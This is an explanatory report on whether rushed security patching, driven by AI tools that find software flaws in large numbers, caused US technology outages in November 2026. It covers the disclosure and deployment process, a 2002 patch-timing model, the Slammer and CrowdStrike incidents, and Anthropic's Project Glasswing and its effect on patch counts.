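# AI vulnerability discovery, rushed patches and the US technology outages of November 2026

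## How a software flaw is found, fixed and deployed

The "patch velocity argument" is one explanation for the technology outages that hit the United States in November 2026. According to this explanation, AI tools find errors in software faster than the organizations that run it can safely test and install fixes. Under pressure to keep up, those organizations rush, and the rushed fixes break working systems.

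Adam Segal, a cyber policy specialist, set out the argument in *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a similar warning from former security officials. Whether the argument applies to a given outage depends on what people were doing to the system when it failed. News reports tend to use "patching" for several different kinds of work.

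### From discovery to a released fix

A vulnerability, or flaw, is an error in software that an attacker could use to do something the owner does not allow, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. For example, a library (ready-made code that programmers build into their own products) that opens compressed files might have contained a flaw for ten years. If the length recorded in a file for its contents is false, the library writes data past the end of the memory reserved for that data. An attacker who prepares such a file carefully can make the computer run the attacker's commands.

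CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between the people who find software flaws and the people who fix them, divides the process into phases and assigns a role to each. In its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the first phase, discovery, involves only the finder. The finder may be an academic, an employee of the software's maker, someone running an AI tool over the code, or a criminal who will tell nobody. An attack that uses a flaw defenders do not yet know about is called a zero-day attack.

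An honest finder sends a report to the maintainer, the company or volunteers responsible for the software. If the maintainer does not answer, or if many companies share the flaw, the finder can send the report to a coordinator such as CERT/CC instead. A good report shows how to reproduce the flaw. Some reports include an exploit, a working method or program that uses the flaw to attack a system.

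The maintainer then triages the report, checking that the flaw is real, judging how much damage it could do and ranking it against the other reports in the queue. The same flaw may be triaged more than once because, as CERT/CC points out, each recipient of a report may need to validate it independently. A company that uses the imaginary library has to spend time checking the flaw even if it turns out to be harmless in the company's own product, for instance because the product rejects files with a false length before the library opens them.

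The maintainer then writes a patch, a change to software that removes a vulnerability or other fault. The library's patch might take a few lines of code. Most of the effort goes into looking for the same mistake elsewhere and checking that the library still opens every legitimate file it opened before. A fault that a patch or update introduces into something that worked is called a regression. Regressions are the central mechanism in the patch velocity argument.

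Fixing a flaw also appears to take more money and labor than finding one. Ari Schwartz, who runs an industry group called the Cybersecurity Coalition, told a June 2026 panel, *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order* (2026), that people in the industry had reported that the AI computing needed to rewrite code was more expensive than the computing needed to find flaws. They also reported that rewriting took more human attention, so companies were moving programmers off new features. This testimony is second-hand and has no figures behind the comparison, but it is consistent with the work involved, because whoever writes a fix has to keep the rest of the software working, while a finder needs only one way in.

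Finally, the maintainer releases the patch and publishes an advisory describing the flaw. The flaw usually also has a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so that everyone can refer to it in the same way. Publication helps both defenders and attackers. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that risk usually rises once a flaw is public because attackers become more likely to write exploits for it. Security researchers measure this danger as time to exploit, which is the time from public disclosure of a vulnerability, or release of its patch, to the first known attack. The figure is negative if the attack comes first.

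### From release to a repaired system

A released patch protects a system only once someone installs it. Deployment means installing a change on the systems an organization runs. The maintainer can do little at this stage, so the work falls to the organizations that use the software, such as banks, hospitals and ministries.

Most of these organizations cannot start patching the imaginary library themselves. They never chose it and may not know its name, but they bought a payroll program, a backup device and a medical scanner that each contain a copy. The maker of each product has to notice the library's advisory, put the new version into its product, test the result and release its own update. To learn whether they are exposed in the meantime, customers need a software inventory that includes packages and libraries. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend such an inventory, but many organizations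 struggle to keep theirs current. Some vendors help by supplying a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components.

Once a patch for the payroll program arrives, the bank's technicians decide how urgent it is compared with the other patches waiting, book a time, download it and confirm it is genuine. They should then test it, because the payroll company has tested it only on its own machines, and the bank runs a mixture of old, new and home-made programs that exists nowhere else. Elizabeth Chernow of the cable company Comcast told the June panel that technicians must make sure a patch in one place is "not taking down something else", and called the process very resource-intensive. Even a careful test can miss a problem that appears only under real traffic.

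For that reason many organizations use a staged rollout, installing a change on a few systems first and on more only if those keep working. Souppaya and Scarfone describe a first round of a few days among technically skilled staff, then a few weeks with a larger group of volunteers, then everybody. In an emergency they would still keep the first round but cut it to between a few minutes and a few hours. An organization that shortens weeks of observation to a few hours loses most of its chance to notice a fault that develops slowly.

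Organizations also delay patches to avoid interrupting important systems. Many patches take effect only after a restart, and an organization may allow an important system to restart only during a maintenance window, a period set aside for planned downtime. If the window comes once a month and the patch arrives the day after, the patch waits a month. Systems that earn money are even harder to stop. In *Patching and preventing issues* (Zorz, 2026), Kunal Modasiya of Qualys, which sells patching tools, says that security teams often have an update ready but the business side refuses to let them install it. Qualys has an interest in describing patching as difficult, but the official guidance lists much the same obstacles.

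Dependencies also slow deployment. The new payroll program may need a newer database, and the bank's tax software may not work with that database, so three changes have to happen in the right order. One flaw may need several patches, or a patch and a new setting. Patches also build on earlier patches, so an organization that has put off routine updates must install those before the urgent patch.

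Old systems can be the worst case, because no patch will come if the vendor has ended support or gone out of business. Where a fault could injure someone, as with a medical scanner, the manufacturer may need to complete long testing and certification before it lets customers update. A hospital that installs a patch before then risks losing its warranty.

While they wait, technicians can apply a mitigation, a measure that blocks or limits an attack without removing the flaw. The bank might stop its software from opening compressed files, or disconnect the payroll server from the internet. Hardening is similar, but it is done before anyone knows which flaw will matter. Technicians change settings, access and software to make attacks more difficult.

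The last step is verification. A server that has the new files on disk but has not restarted may still be running the old code. Restoring a machine from a backup made before the patch brings the flaw back, as does a factory reset. Souppaya and Scarfone therefore recommend confirming that the patch has taken effect and then continuing to check with automated tools, because no staff could check thousands of machines by hand.

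### Patches, upgrades and configuration changes

Joe Levy, chief executive of the security company Sophos, attributed much of the recent disruption to organizations that "patch, update, harden and change the configurations" of their systems (Alspach, 2026, *Sophos CEO On Why The Push To Prevent AI Attacks May Be*). James Lindsay, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* (2026), wrote only of efforts to patch vulnerabilities. Levy's description is broader because it includes many changes that don't fix a particular flaw. Souppaya and Scarfone's official definition of patching is also broad, and includes changes that add new capabilities. Testing the patch velocity argument requires narrower terms.

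A security patch removes a known vulnerability, but it can also cause an outage through a regression, meaning that it breaks something that used to work. This often happens even though the fix works as intended. For example, a repaired library might now reject any file whose stated length is wrong. If an old accounting program has been writing slightly wrong lengths for years without causing problems, the library will reject every file the program produces after the update. A patch can also change existing security settings as a side effect, or leave a machine unable to restart.

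A routine upgrade moves software or equipment to a newer version or model, usually to gain features or capacity or to stay within the vendor's support period. Replacing network equipment is one example. An upgrade changes far more at once than a patch does. The new version may drop a function that another system needs. It may also store data in a form that older machines cannot read, which can make the upgrade hard to reverse. Organizations commonly plan upgrades months ahead, for reasons unrelated to any newly found flaw.

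A configuration change alters settings but not program code. Examples include a new firewall rule, a different route for network traffic and a shorter list of people with access. Such changes look small and sometimes receive less testing than new code, but a central management tool can apply one to every server within minutes. A mistaken firewall rule can cut those servers off from each other and, in a bad case, from the engineers trying to undo it. Mitigation and hardening consist largely of configuration changes, so pressure to secure systems quickly can cause an outage even when no one installs a patch.

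These distinctions determine which outages count as evidence. An outage that follows a hurried security patch supports the argument directly, and one that follows hurried hardening supports Levy's wider version of it. A failed upgrade supports neither unless the organization brought it forward for security reasons, which does happen because an upgrade may be the only way to remove a flaw from old software.

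If a server fails an hour after a patch, investigators still have to show that the patch caused the failure, because timing alone is weak evidence. The system may contain a latent defect, a fault that has no effect until particular conditions trigger it, and any change, or just a busy day, can create those conditions.

### Counting flaws and counting deployments

Engineers who study the reliability of updates track the change failure rate, the share of deployed changes that cause an outage or must be reversed. The number of outages caused by changes is roughly the number of deployments multiplied by the share that cause an outage. The number of flaws, which is the figure reported in headlines, is not part of that calculation.

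Microsoft publishes the main security update for its Windows operating system on the second Tuesday of each month. The update is cumulative, with new security fixes, all the earlier ones and some changes unrelated to security in one package. Microsoft bundles the fixes because machines that have only some of them can become unreliable or remain open to attack. If investigators trace a failure to a "security update", the cause may therefore be a change unrelated to security.

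Microsoft's release of 10 November 2026 fixed 1,093 flaws by one count (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*) and 1,235 by another (Muncaster, 2026, *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws*). Totals for the same release can differ depending on what a reporter includes. No single computer needed all of the fixes, which were spread across Windows, Office, the Azure cloud service and other products (Otto, 2026, *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*). Windows accounted for 726 of them (Huculak, 2026, *Microsoft's November 2026 security update fixes 726 vulnerabilities on Windows*). A company with 5,000 Windows computers had to install one cumulative Windows package on each machine, rather than 726 separate fixes.

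A year earlier, by Krebs's account, Microsoft was fixing around 100 flaws a month. The number has therefore grown about tenfold, while Windows still gets one regular update a month. The total does not measure urgency, since Microsoft rated 63 of the November flaws critical and knew of attacks on just one, in the Outlook email program.

The size of a package still matters because each fix could cause a regression. Suppose, for illustration, that each fix has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking something important at a particular company, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fix in a package of *n* causes trouble is then 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which is about 0.7 percent for 70 fixes and about 7 percent for 726. The company makes one deployment in both cases, but the second is about ten times as likely to go wrong. Its technicians cannot leave out only the faulty fix, because it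 comes in the same package as the rest. More testing before release would lower the odds, and Microsoft lets some business customers try the monthly security updates three weeks early.

One flaw can also require several deployments. The flaw in the imaginary library leads to separate updates for the payroll program, the backup device and the scanner, each with its own test and maintenance window. Emergency releases add deployments as well. When a problem cannot wait for the next monthly release, on the second Tuesday, Microsoft issues what it calls an out-of-band release, which administrators generally have to install outside their normal schedule, even if it fixes only one flaw.

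## The choice between patching fast and patching safely before 2025

Administrators had to choose between patching fast and patching safely long before AI tools began finding flaws in large numbers. In 2002 the standard advice was to install security patches "immediately", according to *When should one apply security patches?*, an article on the Linux news site LWN. The article objected that the patch itself might be broken, and described a new study of how long administrators should wait before installing one.

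### A 2002 model of the best day to patch

*Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) followed the Code Red and Nimda outbreaks of 2001. Both were worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human action, and they spread so quickly that some analysts doubted whether administrators could ever patch in time. The paper started from two risks that change after a vendor releases a patch. The risk of attack rises at first, because exploits spread among attackers. The risk from the patch falls, because other people install it and report any trouble. This second risk falls only because administrators learn more about the patch, which was either good or bad from the day of its release.

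They advised administrators to patch on the first day *t* when

p_fail(t) × e_recover + e_patch ≤ p_breach(t) × e_breach

Here p_fail is the chance that the patch is faulty, e_recover is the expense of recovering if it is, and e_patch is the expense of installing it. If the system stays unpatched, p_breach is the chance of a break-in and e_breach is the expense of cleaning up afterwards. An administrator following this rule waits until patching is, on average, no more expensive than not patching.

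Beattie and colleagues compared break-ins and bad patches by how much of administrators' working time each would take up. They thought a break-in would usually take longer to fix, because someone has to work out what the intruder changed. But they said a bad patch would be worse if, for example, it corrupted files for a year before anyone noticed.

To estimate p_fail, they examined 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001, of which 112 had patches. Vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or about 18 percent. In a later mailing-list post, Adam Shostack, one of the study's authors, gave the figure as about one patch in six (Shostack, in *Microsoft and Security*). Half of the faulty patches had a public warning within 17.5 days, but the slowest warning took 500 days. In 16 of the 20 cases, the vendor released a corrected patch along with the warning. Three of the corrected patches were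 faulty too.

These figures aren't a change failure rate. A vendor may revise a patch because it fails to close the hole, not only because it crashes machines, and many customers may never have run into the fault. Beattie and colleagues also had to make some awkward judgments. One Microsoft patch worked for four months, until Microsoft released a large package of Windows updates that conflicted with it. They counted it as bad for the whole six months before its revision.

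The researchers could not estimate the other half of the model, the chance of attack, because many victims never reported break-ins and nobody had a good count of the vulnerable machines. They therefore looked only at the patches. They found that the discovery of faults slowed at about 10 and 30 days after release, and recommended patching on one of those two days. They acknowledged that this pattern might be due to chance, since the sample had only 20 faulty patches.

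The advice was also meant for administrators who could not test everything themselves. Organizations with a high risk of attack and plenty of testing staff were still advised to patch at once. According to a footnote, the delay would work much less well if everybody adopted it, since waiting helps only if others install the patch first and find its faults.

### Slammer and the cost of waiting

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began to spread on 25 January 2003, less than three months after Beattie and colleagues presented their paper. It infected machines that had not been patched against a flaw in SQL Server 2000, Microsoft's database program, and in MSDE, a smaller version of it. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. The worm reached more than 90 percent of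 vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and infected at least 75,000 in all.

The worm could move this fast because it fit into a single packet of 404 bytes. An infected machine sent copies to random internet addresses as quickly as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. The damage came from this traffic, which overloaded networks and took database servers out of action. The worm did not delete or steal anything.

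*Slammer* (Panko, 2003) collects reports of the effects. Most of Bank of America's 13,000 cash machines became unavailable, and Continental Airlines delayed flights while its staff worked on paper. Dispatchers at an emergency call center near Seattle, which served two police departments and at least 14 fire departments, also went back to paper. Most broadband customers in South Korea lost their connections. Jason Healey, a security researcher, was working at an investment bank at the time. He recalls in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) that the bank cut itself off from the internet for a week while it patched, which cost millions of dollars. Patching late caused that bank a longer outage than most bad patches would.

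Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw on 24 July 2002, six months before Slammer, and labeled it critical. An administrator who followed the 2002 study and waited 30 days would have been safe by the end of August. Slammer is therefore evidence against leaving a patch uninstalled for half a year, but not against a short, deliberate delay. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023) notes that a patch had also been available for months before the later worm WannaCry. Code Red is a harder case for the 30-day advice because, by Panko's account, the flaw it exploited had been widely known for only about a month.

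Many administrators had reasons to delay patching. The July patch required them to make many changes by hand. In October Microsoft included the fix in a larger patch, which interfered with SQL Server under some circumstances. Two weeks later Microsoft issued a second patch to correct that. According to Microsoft's security bulletin (2002), administrators who installed the second patch after the first had to answer "No" to a prompt about overwriting existing files, or they would lose the security fix. On 26 January 2003, the day after the outbreak, Microsoft released a combined version with an automatic installer.

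Earlier bad patches had also made customers wary. In December 2002 Microsoft released a Windows NT patch that could crash computers and, according to Panko, did not withdraw it until February. The head of one web design firm said he was usually better off "playing Russian roulette with the hackers" than installing patches. Other administrators had no sympathy, and one reported updating every server within 72 hours of the July release. Microsoft had left many of its own servers unpatched, according to internal emails described in InformationWeek's *Microsoft Was Vulnerable To Worm 2* (2003).

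Like the imaginary library, MSDE was built into other companies' products, including some medical equipment and at least two security programs, so some victims did not know they had anything to patch. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had patched all its servers in July 2002, but desktop computers containing MSDE became infected and clogged its network. Even organizations with no vulnerable machines had slower internet. Beattie and colleagues' model leaves out this harm to others because each administrator in it weighs only the organization's own losses, so a delay that suits one company may be too long for everyone else.

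### CrowdStrike and the cost of haste

The best-known failure in the other direction came on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than one percent of the total, but many of them ran essential services. Airlines canceled flights, some emergency call centers stopped working and bankers could not process trades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages*. Gorelick (2024) reported an estimate of $5.4 billion in damage to Fortune 500 companies, the largest US companies by revenue. Delta Air Lines put its own cost at $500 million.

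The update contained new instructions for recognizing a kind of attack and did not fix a vulnerability. CrowdStrike classed it as configuration data, not program code. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated Falcon. New versions of the program went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everybody else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection instructions took a faster route, designed to respond to new threats "at operational speed". CrowdStrike did not stage their release and customers could not postpone them, so even a company that kept Falcon one version behind could receive the faulty instructions.

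The underlying defect was about five months old. In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a version of Falcon with a new type of detection rule. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition of this type listed 21 inputs, while the program supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because the tests and early rules all had a wildcard, a symbol that matches anything, in the 21st field, so the program never looked up the value. One of the rules sent out on 19 July required a specific value there, and Falcon tried to read it from memory beyond the end of its list. Because Falcon ran in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole machine.

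CrowdStrike checked the new rules before release, but its checking tool was built to expect that the program would supply all 21 inputs, so it passed the faulty rule. The engineers also relied on their tests from March and on the fact that earlier rules of this type had worked. They did not try the new rules on a running copy of Falcon first. Doing so would probably have exposed the crash at once.

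CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. That protected machines that had not yet received it, but machines that kept crashing could not download a correction. Technicians had to start those computers in a special mode and delete the bad file, often going from desk to desk, as the security chief of a New York law firm described in *A risky trade-off made CrowdStrike's outage so devastating* (Goldman, 2024). The number of Windows machines running Falcon and online did not return to about 99 percent of its usual level until 29 July.

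The haste was in the design of CrowdStrike's fast release route, which gave up the protection of a staged rollout for speed. Nobody at the company was racing to fix a particular vulnerability that night, and CrowdStrike described the release as part of regular operations. Because the outage followed a configuration change, it fits the wider version of the patch velocity argument better than the narrow one about security patches. The US Government Accountability Office's *Cyber Resiliency* (2024) attributed the outage to human error and stressed the need to test software before installing it.

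A very short delay would have been enough here, because the fault appeared within minutes. Any machine that was switched off during the 78 minutes was unaffected.

### The trade-off in numbers

A simplified version of the 2002 model combines both kinds of cost. If an organization waits *t* days before installing a patch, its expected cost is

(chance of attack by day t × loss from attack) + (chance the patch still hides a fault on day t × loss from breakage)

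The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. The example assumes that a successful attack and a broken system would each cost a company the same amount. The chance of attack is *h* for each day the system stays unpatched, so over a short period the chance of attack by day *t* is roughly h × t. The patch has a 5 percent chance of hiding a serious fault on the day of release. Other users gradually find such faults, so the chance that one remains hidden on day *t* is 5% × e^(−t/10), or about 1.8 percent after ten days and 0.25 percent after thirty.

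| Daily chance of attack (h) | Best delay | Chance of attack during the delay | Remaining fault risk | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | about 23 days | 1.2% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| 0.2% | about 9 days | 1.8% | 2% | 3.8% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 5% | 5% |

Waiting initially lowers the fault risk by half a percentage point a day. If attackers add half a point a day to the risk of a break-in, the company gains nothing by waiting and should patch at once. If they add only a twentieth of a point a day, waiting is worthwhile for about 23 days, until the fault risk is falling just as slowly.

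Beattie and colleagues' own rule gives somewhat different answers. They told administrators to patch on the day the two risks become equal and described it as the day with the lowest total risk, but those days generally differ. With these numbers, the risks become equal after about 17, 10 and 6 days in the three cases, and patching then raises the combined risk less than one percentage point above its minimum in each case. Under their rule, administrators would also never patch on the first day if the chance of attack starts at zero, however steeply it then climbs.

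When attacks become more likely, a company should accept more breakage from patches. Between the first and last rows of the table, the daily chance of attack rises tenfold, and so does the fault risk the company should accept, from 0.5 to 5 percent. More of its patches will cause trouble even though the patches are no worse and its staff are no more careless. If the company kept its old delay of 23 days to avoid outages, its combined risk in the last case would be about 12 percent instead of 5. A rise in outages after hurried patching can therefore result from a sensible decision. Judging that decision also requires an estimate of how many break-ins the hurry prevented, which news coverage doesn't provide.

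Larger losses from a break-in, relative to those from a broken system, favor earlier patching, just as faster attacks do. If the loss from a break-in would be ten times the loss from a broken system, a company should patch at once even if its daily chance of attack is only 0.05 percent. In a hospital department where a failed machine could injure a patient, the broken system may be the greater loss, which could justify a longer wait. The losses can also be hard to compare, since one may be stolen data and the other hours of downtime. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams later built an economic model around that difference, treating the arrival of patches as shocks to both the confidentiality and the availability of a system.

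Time to exploit has since fallen sharply, which pushes organizations toward the bottom of the table. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicted that AI would let attackers write exploits very soon after a patch came out, making quick patching critical, but warned that careless rollouts could still cause downtime. In August 2026, Ivan Milenkovic of Qualys, which sells patching tools, said in The Stack's *Patch Tuesday* that "for the very first time" he thought the risk of not patching outweighed the risk of a patch bringing down a service. In the model, however, that point comes at different times for different systems. A badly exposed server had probably reached it by 2002, while a well-isolated one may not have reached it yet.

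### What the model leaves out

In the simple model, the chance of attack is constant. In practice it may stay low for weeks and then jump when someone publishes an exploit, so an administrator who is waiting to patch should watch for news and be ready to patch early.

It also deals with one patch at a time, whereas an organization usually has many waiting, and installing them together brings further risks. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models this situation more closely. In its model, new flaws keep appearing across a network of connected systems, and staff can repair only so many at once. When the queue grows too long, they also become worse at identifying urgent cases. The backlog then raises the chance that an attacker gets in and moves from one system to the next. Some delays in such a network happen because patches are waiting in the queue, not because anyone has weighed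 the risk of patching against the risk of waiting.

The example also leaves out testing. Its fault risk falls only because other users find problems, but an organization can find some itself by testing. Beattie and colleagues acknowledged that trying a patch on a copy of the system would give a much better estimate of the risk, but left it out because they were writing for people who lacked the resources to do so for every patch. Testing capacity has remained scarce. *Software Security Patch Management* (2020), a review of earlier research, found that most patch testing was still manual and that some practitioners skipped it for small patches because of the work involved. The law firm security chief who spoke to Goldman said that several updates sometimes arrived within 24 hours, so a team trying to test them all "would just never be done".

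Finally, the model considers only patching and waiting. Beattie and colleagues excluded switching off a vulnerable service, arguing that an organization that could manage without the service probably should not be running it. But a mitigation can be much narrower. Slammer entered through a network port that few organizations needed to leave open to the internet. Moore and colleagues found that many sites were blocking the port within an hour of the outbreak, which reduced the traffic but came too late to stop the infections. A company that had blocked it in advance, on every route into its network, would have been at much less risk from the worm while it tested the patch. In the example, a mitigation that cut the daily chance of attack from 0.5 to 0.05 percent would change the best delay from none to about 23 days.

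## How AI multiplied the number of known flaws, 2025 to October 2026

Microsoft released patches at a fairly steady rate until 2026. Its busiest year had been 2020, when it fixed 1,261 flaws, according to Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable. On 13 October 2026 alone, it released fixes for more than 1,400, as Krebs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Most of the growth came after April 2026, but specialists had been warning about it since 2025.

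### The warnings of 2025 and early 2026

In June 2025 the AI agent XBOW took first place in HackerOne's ranking of those who report software flaws. It was the first non-human to do so, according to TechCentral.ie's *Former US cyber official says AI-powered vulnerability detection will make things worse* (2025). An agent is a program in which an AI model plans and carries out many steps by itself. HackerOne is a company through which outside researchers report flaws to software makers.

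That September Rob Joyce, former head of the National Security Agency's Cybersecurity Directorate, told a Google conference that AI had already outpaced people at finding flaws. He doubted that defenders would find and patch every flaw before criminals could use it, as some people hoped, because "we suck at patching". He was mainly concerned about deploying patches. He thought Google and other large companies might keep up, but said that much of the technology in use is old or unsupported, or has nobody available to install a patch.

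AI models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. In February 2026, Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, found more than 500 serious and previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting, Axios reported in *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Anyone may read and reuse open-source code, and volunteers maintain much of it.

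In a joint interview at the RSA security conference in San Francisco in March 2026, three security leaders said they expected two or three years of upheaval because AI was finding flaws much faster than defenders could respond (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*). They were Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant; Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command; and Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology companies. Mandia has an interest in this forecast, since his new company, Armadin, works on AI security.

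Stamos put the bottleneck earlier in the process than Joyce had. He said AI companies had found thousands of flaws that they lacked the capacity to verify or patch. Some were in code that thousands of programmers had already reviewed, including an old flaw in the core of Linux. He also thought each new generation of models might find hundreds more flaws in the same programs, so a project could work through one batch of reports and soon face another.

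### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The project gave about 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. The aim was to let them repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects.

Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained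 more than five times the usual number of patches.

Anthropic chose these examples, and it sells the model. Ari Schwartz of the Cybersecurity Coalition gave a similar account from the companies' side at the June panel *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order*. One member, which he did not name, had told him that two years earlier it had to rush out patches for about 50 flaws. With Mythos it was finding 40 a day, which Schwartz called a 300-fold increase. The company also had fewer staff than before.

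Anthropic let more organizations into Project Glasswing in June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). By August, its business customers could have Mythos 5, a newer model, scan their own code, according to SecurityWeek. Other companies' models were also improving, and Anthropic acknowledged that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws.

### How a model finds, confirms and repairs a flaw

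A scan usually starts with a harness, an ordinary program that directs the AI model. In the harness that Anthropic offers to security teams, Claude first maps the code and then starts many copies of itself to search different parts. A separate tool identifies likely attack targets so the copies look there first. In the imaginary library that opens compressed files, the code that reads files from strangers is an obvious target.

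Each copy reads its part of the code and follows the data through it. The copy reading the library would find that the program never checks the length recorded in a file against the file's actual contents. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic says its tool reasons about such connections as a human researcher would and catches errors that older scanning programs can miss.

To test whether the suspected flaw is real, the model can write a file with a false length, open it with the library and check whether the program crashes. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces, before anyone has checked it. The tool can then re-examine the candidate in several stages, rate its confidence and severity, and suggest a fix. In Anthropic's commercial product, a person must approve the fix before deployment.

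Searching is easy to expand because copies of an AI model work in parallel. A company that pays for twice as much computing can search twice as much code, and a false alarm does little harm at this stage.

Confirmation is harder because a crash does not prove that an attacker could do any harm. Someone has to check whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, whether the project promised to protect against that kind of misuse and whether another researcher has already reported the problem. The answers often depend on how people use the software, which may not be clear from the code alone. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce its findings, judge their severity and write the reports. It says this human work is the step that limits the whole process.

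Experts also disagree about the same finding. By November the outside firms had checked 6,376 candidates, about a sixth of the total, and confirmed 94.2 percent of them as real, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). The confirmed flaws include some that had already been reported and some that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because the affected code can't normally be reached.

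Maintainers judge AI vulnerability reports more strictly. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He had examined 34 of them by 6 November and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, whose software encrypts much internet traffic, had a better experience. He called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling", but said Anthropic's were as good as those from people and sometimes better, according to *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026). He found reports with a working exploit most useful because an engineer could verify them immediately.

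Claude's severity ratings have a similar problem. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. A maintainer who trusted Claude's ratings would treat nearly every flaw as urgent and get little help in deciding what to fix first.

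Repairing a flaw takes even longer. In May, serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A model can suggest a missing length check in seconds, but the maintainer still has to test it and will be responsible for the new code for years.

How quickly flaws can be fixed depends partly on who owns the code. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says this was possible because they were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal exchange of reports. Repair may also come to take less effort. Bob Lord, a specialist in secure software design, told a July panel that some defenders had begun using AI to fix every flaw instead of ranking them first, an idea he said would have seemed silly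 a year before.

### Microsoft's monthly fixes and the public catalogue

Microsoft fixed about 170 flaws in October 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Stanciuc (2026) cites in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*. Sophos (2025) noted that this was a record at the time. For November, a more ordinary month, Ullrich (2025) counted 80 fixes in *Microsoft Patch Tuesday for November 2025*. Petri's *Microsoft’s March 2026 Patch Tuesday Updates Fix 8 Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives a total of 84 for March 2026, the month before Glasswing began.

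Microsoft's monthly count of fixes then climbed. Petri (2026) counted 138 in May, and CrowdStrike's *June 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026) counted 206 in June. The July count was 622, according to *Two Sandbox Escapes, One Coalition, and 622 Patches* (2026), a summary by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, of the panel it held where Lord spoke. The count fell to 400 in August, then rose to 974 in September, according to Qualys' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, September 2026 Security Update Review* (2026). In October it reached 1,413, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*. That is about eight times the October 2025 count, which was itself unusually high.

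The public catalogue of CVEs, which covers software from all makers, also grew. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted 93,450 entries published in 2026 by 9 November. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the year's total was above 100,000 by the middle of the month, more than twice that of 2025, and that VulnCheck credits most of the surge to AI.

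### How much of the rise comes from AI

These totals of known flaws can rise because people find more flaws, record more of those they find, or change the counting rules.

Counting rules change the monthly totals by around a tenth, which cannot explain an eightfold rise. For July 2026, Qualys gave Microsoft's total as 570 and the think tank as 622, while The Stack (2026) put it above 630. For October 2025, SANS Internet Storm Center's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday October 2025* (2025) left out flaws in Microsoft's cloud systems and in other companies' software, and counted 157 instead of about 170.

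Decisions about what to record could affect the count much more. Lisa Olson, who manages security programs at Microsoft, told the July panel that if the industry gave a CVE to everything AI models found that year, "we may get to 5 million CVEs". She asked whether anybody could digest that. By her estimate, the published total is a small part of what the tools could produce, and a company could raise or lower its own count by changing what it records.

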